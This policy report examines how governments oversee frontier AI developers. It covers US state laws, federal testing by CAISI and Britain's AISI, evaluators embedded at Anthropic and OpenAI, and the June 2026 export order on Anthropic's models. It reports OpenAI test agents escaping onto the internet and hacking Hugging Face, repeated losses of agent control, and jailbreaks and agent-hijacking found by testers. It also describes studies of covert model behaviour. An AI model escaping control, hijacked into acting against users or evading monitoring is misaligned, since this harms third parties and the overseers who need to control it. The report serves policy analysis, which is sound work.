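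### What a second review costs

Mutual recognition saves a lot of work. According to Boeing, the MAX 10 programme took nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. If the nine foreign authorities on the JATR had each repeated those flights, they would have added about 18,000 hours, mostly to confirm what Boeing and the FAA already knew. Small countries could not repeat the tests at all. Large ones would have to hire scarce specialists, and even the FAA did not have enough of them for the first MAX.

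But when every country relies on one regulator, that regulator's mistakes affect them all. John Gradek of McGill University says in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had more or less "rubber-stamped" the original Boeing 737 MAX.

A second review helps most when it is likely to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of two regulators has an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous fault. If their chances are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second regulator only rereads the first one's file, and the file omits the fault, the chance that both miss it stays close to 20%. With MCAS, the documents were a large part of the problem. A foreign regulator would have learned more by flying the aircraft with a simulated sensor failure than by rechecking the FAA's paperwork. With frontier models, governments could likewise accept the home country's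 routine tests and run a few of their own on whatever is new or most dangerous.

Independent reviews can also cause long delays and political trouble, as Canada found with business jets from the American company Gulfstream. The FAA certified the G500 in 2018 and three other models between 2019 and 2025. Canada's regulator worried that fuel might freeze in very cold conditions, a reasonable concern given the country's winters. Gradek says the FAA had granted an exemption letting Gulfstream deal with icing later. He also attributes part of the delay to retirements and staff transfers.

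In January 2026 President Trump said he was decertifying all Canadian-made aircraft and threatened a 50% tariff until Canada approved the jets. The FAA does not appear to have the legal power to revoke a certificate for economic reasons, and no president had ever directly decertified an aircraft, according to an industry consultant cited in *Trump says he’s decertifying Canada-made aircraft and threatens 50% tariffs* (Maruf and Isidore, 2026). Canada approved the four models in February. Its transport minister denied that the threat had influenced the decision, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the regulator had resolved its concern about the fuel or given in to the threat.

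## The United States: oversight where most leading developers are based

A foreign authority that accepts an FAA certificate relies on an agency that can demand tests and refuse to approve a design. No American agency has comparable powers over frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States, but US oversight of them consists mainly of a few state laws, voluntary federal testing, and inspectors the companies have agreed to let in.

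### What a home government can reach

A developer's home government can use its own courts to reach people and documents that other governments can only ask about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. In November he sued the company under state law on public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a San Francisco court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI has its headquarters in the city, so it could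 not easily ignore such an order. A foreign regulator that tested only models on sale would never have examined the experimental models the agents ran on.

Governments elsewhere often depend on a company's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, although the two had previously worked together (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The US government also controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

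### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because he thought it too burdensome. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), or who has begun training one and intends to pass that threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training.

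A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to these companies, and only they face its civil penalties.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It describes how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by helping someone make or release a weapon such as a nerve agent, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading human control. The company sets its own thresholds and precautions. The state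 can penalise it for failing to publish or follow its framework, or for making materially false statements about the risks.

All frontier developers must also publish a report describing a new model's intended uses and any restrictions when they release it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

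The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which seems to exclude a cyberattack that steals confidential data but does less than $1 billion of damage. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

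The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake. OpenAI also wants a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could lead them to break into another company's systems.

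SB 53 covers internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statute gives the office no power to enter a developer's premises and test the model.

Other governments receive even less information. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be missing even from the copies that legislators and the governor receive. State officials may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not list foreign governments as recipients. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information. A regulator in a country where a model had done harm might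 learn from that report that an incident had occurred, but not which company was responsible.

Employees can tell the authorities what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

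Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of that revenue. A penalty of this size would matter little to the largest developers, though they might care about the publicity.

California can also accept federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this route complies with California's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones, and breaks California law if it fails to meet them. This is a limited form of recognition, similar to an aviation authority's reliance on a foreign certificate. Only federal rules can be designated,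 so a report to a foreign regulator would not count.

California's law defines a developer without any territorial limit. The law firm Baker Botts expects the state to apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws on businesses that have enough contact with California (*California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, 2025). A developer in Paris or Beijing could therefore have to publish a framework if its model and revenue were large enough and it served Californian customers. California would find it harder to collect a fine if the developer had no office or assets in the United States.

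### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

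The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a more explicit territorial link than in California's law. A foreign company that offers its model to New Yorkers could therefore be covered without having an office in the state. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The choice of supervisor may matter more. New York is creating an office for AI within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could ask for more than California does without a new statute. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will share enforcement against large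 developers with the state's attorney general and can approve federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

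Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is known as pre-emption, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws through executive action. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. The administration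 can still sue states and withhold money, which might lead a state to weaken its law.

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed in November to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January.

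For now, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule. Even with a federal floor, somebody would have to decide which state laws were stricter than the federal one. A state law might have a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Until Congress or the courts settle the matter, a foreign regulator has to deal with several American counterparts instead of one.

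### Testing by the federal government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main technical body for AI. It has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has also evaluated Chinese models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* says the agreements cover unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

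These tests can find faults that a company has missed. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an intruder control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites. Early access to the product helped the CAISI team understand how it worked.

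Voluntary testing is much weaker when the testers can't check the company's corrections. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it may well have. But the institute could not properly test the final version before the launch, so the public had only the company's assurance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that government testing, in Britain or the United States, does limited good when companies don't have to act on the results.

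The Trump administration considered a stricter system in May, when officials discussed requiring government clearance before some releases. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the requirement to the approval of new drugs. The executive order that followed kept early access voluntary and did not authorise mandatory licensing. The government can still put informal pressure on companies, as it did over GPT-5.6, but the order gives it no power to withhold approval.

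### Inspectors inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump described it as morally binding.

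Anthropic went further than the accord in October, when it brought in six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives them company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French account of the terms, lists what they cannot normally see: customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when an assessment really needs them.

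METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, including the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

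OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the assignment, they may see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. It will publish two reports.
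- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). It can choose its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

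OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

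In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

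Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an audit of the company because its remit includes safety practices. But METR's team is small, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because reading its internal documents would take most of their time.

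Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR works by agreement with the company and cannot order it to stop a training run. Anyone can read METR's reports, unlike those under SB 53. METR has published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic in October. A foreign regulator may learn more from such a report than from anything California is allowed to send it.

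### How far other countries can rely on it

US authorities have the best access to developers, but they still struggle to get information. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has ruled on the dispute. If the attorney general is right, even a prosecutor in the company's own state could not get a full account in almost two months. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating.

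Governments that host a profitable industry may not want to restrain it. At the federal level, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In California, the Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, so a financial interest does not rule out enforcement. But people in other countries can't vote in California, and officials there have less reason to act on harm that happens abroad.

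Other governments can reasonably treat published American findings as evidence, especially when an outside evaluator controls publication. They have much less reason to treat a system's release in the United States as proof of safety, because no authority has to approve the release.

### Regulating the company or the model

Under SB 53, a model's training determines which developers are covered, but many of the law's duties concern the company as a whole. Entity-based regulation goes further by focusing oversight mainly on the developer, including its security, testing and management. Aviation regulators oversee both products and companies, certifying an aircraft's design and licensing the airline that flies it.

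The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for regulating the developer. The models involved were experimental, so a check just before release would have come too late. The alleged failures were also partly in the company's test environment and monitoring, and examining the model alone would not reveal them. A developer can train and modify many models in a year, but its security and its procedures for stopping a dangerous experiment affect all of them. A foreign regulator can also identify a company more easily than the latest version of a model.

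A company-wide rule still needs a threshold, and revenue is an imperfect one because a small company could build a dangerous model before its revenue reached $500 million. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary.

Critics reply that such rules will slow innovation. Baker Botts reports their concern that compliance costs will burden AI companies and that differing state laws will add to the work. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through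 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

These objections are weak against SB 53 as it stands. Its revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work, and the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. The objections are stronger against compulsory audits. A draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have required licensed auditors every six months, with full access to a large developer's records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Such audits would take up safety staff's time and create more opportunities for secrets to leak. They would also give independent auditors a legal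 right to the kind of access that METR now has only because Anthropic agreed to it.

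## The June 2026 US order cutting foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two frontier models that were already in use. Within hours the company had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days and showed other governments how much their own oversight depended on the US government.

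### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use such models to find and fix software weaknesses.

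Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why he was imposing the restrictions.

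The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the US, such as a Canadian student in Ohio. An internet service can usually estimate a customer's location, but not their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once, so it suspended both models for all users. If Lutnick had barred only connections from certain countries, Anthropic could have blocked those and kept serving most of its customers.

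The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also affected the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. About 100 organisations, all American, regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

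On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks in the models, fix them and work with the government. It also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

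### Export licences and deemed exports

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers, and the Export Administration Regulations contain its detailed rules.

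US export rules cover more than shipments, because people can carry technology in their heads. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, although nothing has crossed a border.

BIS usually publishes its controls, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. The letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that they also don't need sign-off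 from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind. It cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
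- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds have problems. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before a technology is controlled. They also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, whatever their nationality or job. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but they know of no precedent for applying section 744.22 to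 every foreigner.

The government could answer that items sold to harmless buyers sometimes end up with hostile ones, which export officials call diversion. That risk is real, but by itself it would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to a spy, so the government would also have to judge how likely diversion is.

### Whether answering a query exports anything

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

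The weights are the part of a model that fits most easily into export law, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The Biden administration put some weights on the export control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. But customers never receive Fable 5's weights, so a control on them would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

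Some outputs might count as controlled technology too. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain items, so an answer that helped somebody build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help make.

The department's case is weakest on access. In published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

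The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can acquire some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

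This is a good reply for ordinary customers, who ask only a few questions, but it is less convincing for a company that sends millions of queries to copy the model. The department could have tried to restrict only such companies, but its order did not distinguish them from everyone else.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on it. Developers still have to take the threat seriously. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

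### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. He said that a highly credible partner had demonstrated the bypass, that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. There was also a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

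If Sacks is right, it made sense to act before debating the matter, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice for officials who believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. In later tests by Anthropic, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic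 tested could do the same.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company says federal testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but others can check them because they are specific and several of the models it tested are on sale. Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no technical findings. On the public evidence, the bypass looks less serious than Sacks suggested, though the government may have had secret information that would change this assessment.

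Hoefer describes two standards for officials. They could ask whether a model gives an adversary something new, a test Anthropic thinks it passed, or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if competing models have it too. The second standard is easier to apply and lets them act before it is too late, but it would cover many more models. The department's action fits neither standard well, because it restricted only Anthropic's models, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the department had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking abilities.

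Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But OpenAI came under similar pressure over GPT-5.6 that month.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts. Three days after releasing its model, Anthropic learned that the model was unacceptable, which it could not have known in advance from any published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, which would at least let other developers know whether their models are covered.

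### How Britain's AI Security Institute tests foreign models

Britain has one of the leading government bodies for testing frontier models, although most of the models come from American companies. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime.

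The institute has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release. Developers agree to give it access, often before launch, and its staff measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer and publish some of them. In April 2026, for example, they tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated attack on a computer network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

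Anthropic listed the institute among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A minister confirmed in the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that might give instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or stop dangerous releases, but the minister replied that existing sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks.

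AISI also works with similar bodies abroad. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. That November, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network. In joint exercises since then, members have run the same tests on the same models and compared results, partly to find out why two competent teams might get different answers.

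Most members of the network, unlike port inspectors, have no legal right to inspect. They can test open-weight models whenever they like but need the developer's permission to test closed models properly.

### Whether the institute lost access

Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says the June order reportedly affected AISI, along with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. British officials did not confirm this. The minister told the Lords that the models were "unavailable worldwide", which suggests that AISI had also lost access, but she did not say so directly.

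AISI very likely lost access under the order, which covered every foreign national. Anthropic said it had removed access for all users, and the organisations approved on 26 June were all American, so AISI's staff probably could not use either model until 30 June at the earliest. They had finished their tests before the launch, but Anthropic was changing Fable 5's safeguards during those weeks. CAISI could test the new version before the public regained access, but AISI probably could not.

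The loss was temporary, since AISI later published work on how Mythos 5 behaved as an agent. In January, the minister Narayan told Parliament that the government doesn't usually say which models the institute is testing (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion may help the institute keep developers' trust, but it also means the public may not find out when the institute has lost access to a model.

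### How allied governments responded

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected America's allies.

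Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but withdrew the offer days later because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". On 1 July a Commission spokesman said that the EU still wanted Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). That model comes from OpenAI, which is also a US company, so a similar order could cut off the EU's access to it too.

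British ministers avoided criticising Washington. They said they were in touch with the US government and pointed to £1.6 billion for Britain's AI industry, including £1.1 billion for hardware. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the government to pay for a British model as well. A minister agreed only to discuss the idea with her department. She argued that Britain would gain more influence by making things other countries need, such as specialised chips.

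In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's leak of American surveillance files in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives, and some of the distrust has lasted. Lutnick's order also sorted people by nationality and put allies in the same category as adversaries.

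William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to become suppliers. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, because some exports will always reach China and Russia. Other suppliers of frontier AI may take a long time to emerge. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate.

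### American testers first

Lifting the order did not restore the old arrangements. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The company gave no reason, and some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times' reporting.

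Better evidence of such a request came later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their latest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the administration applied it unevenly, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier.

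Shutting out AISI harms American users as well as British ones, because it removes a second review like the one European pilots gave the Boeing 737 MAX. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.

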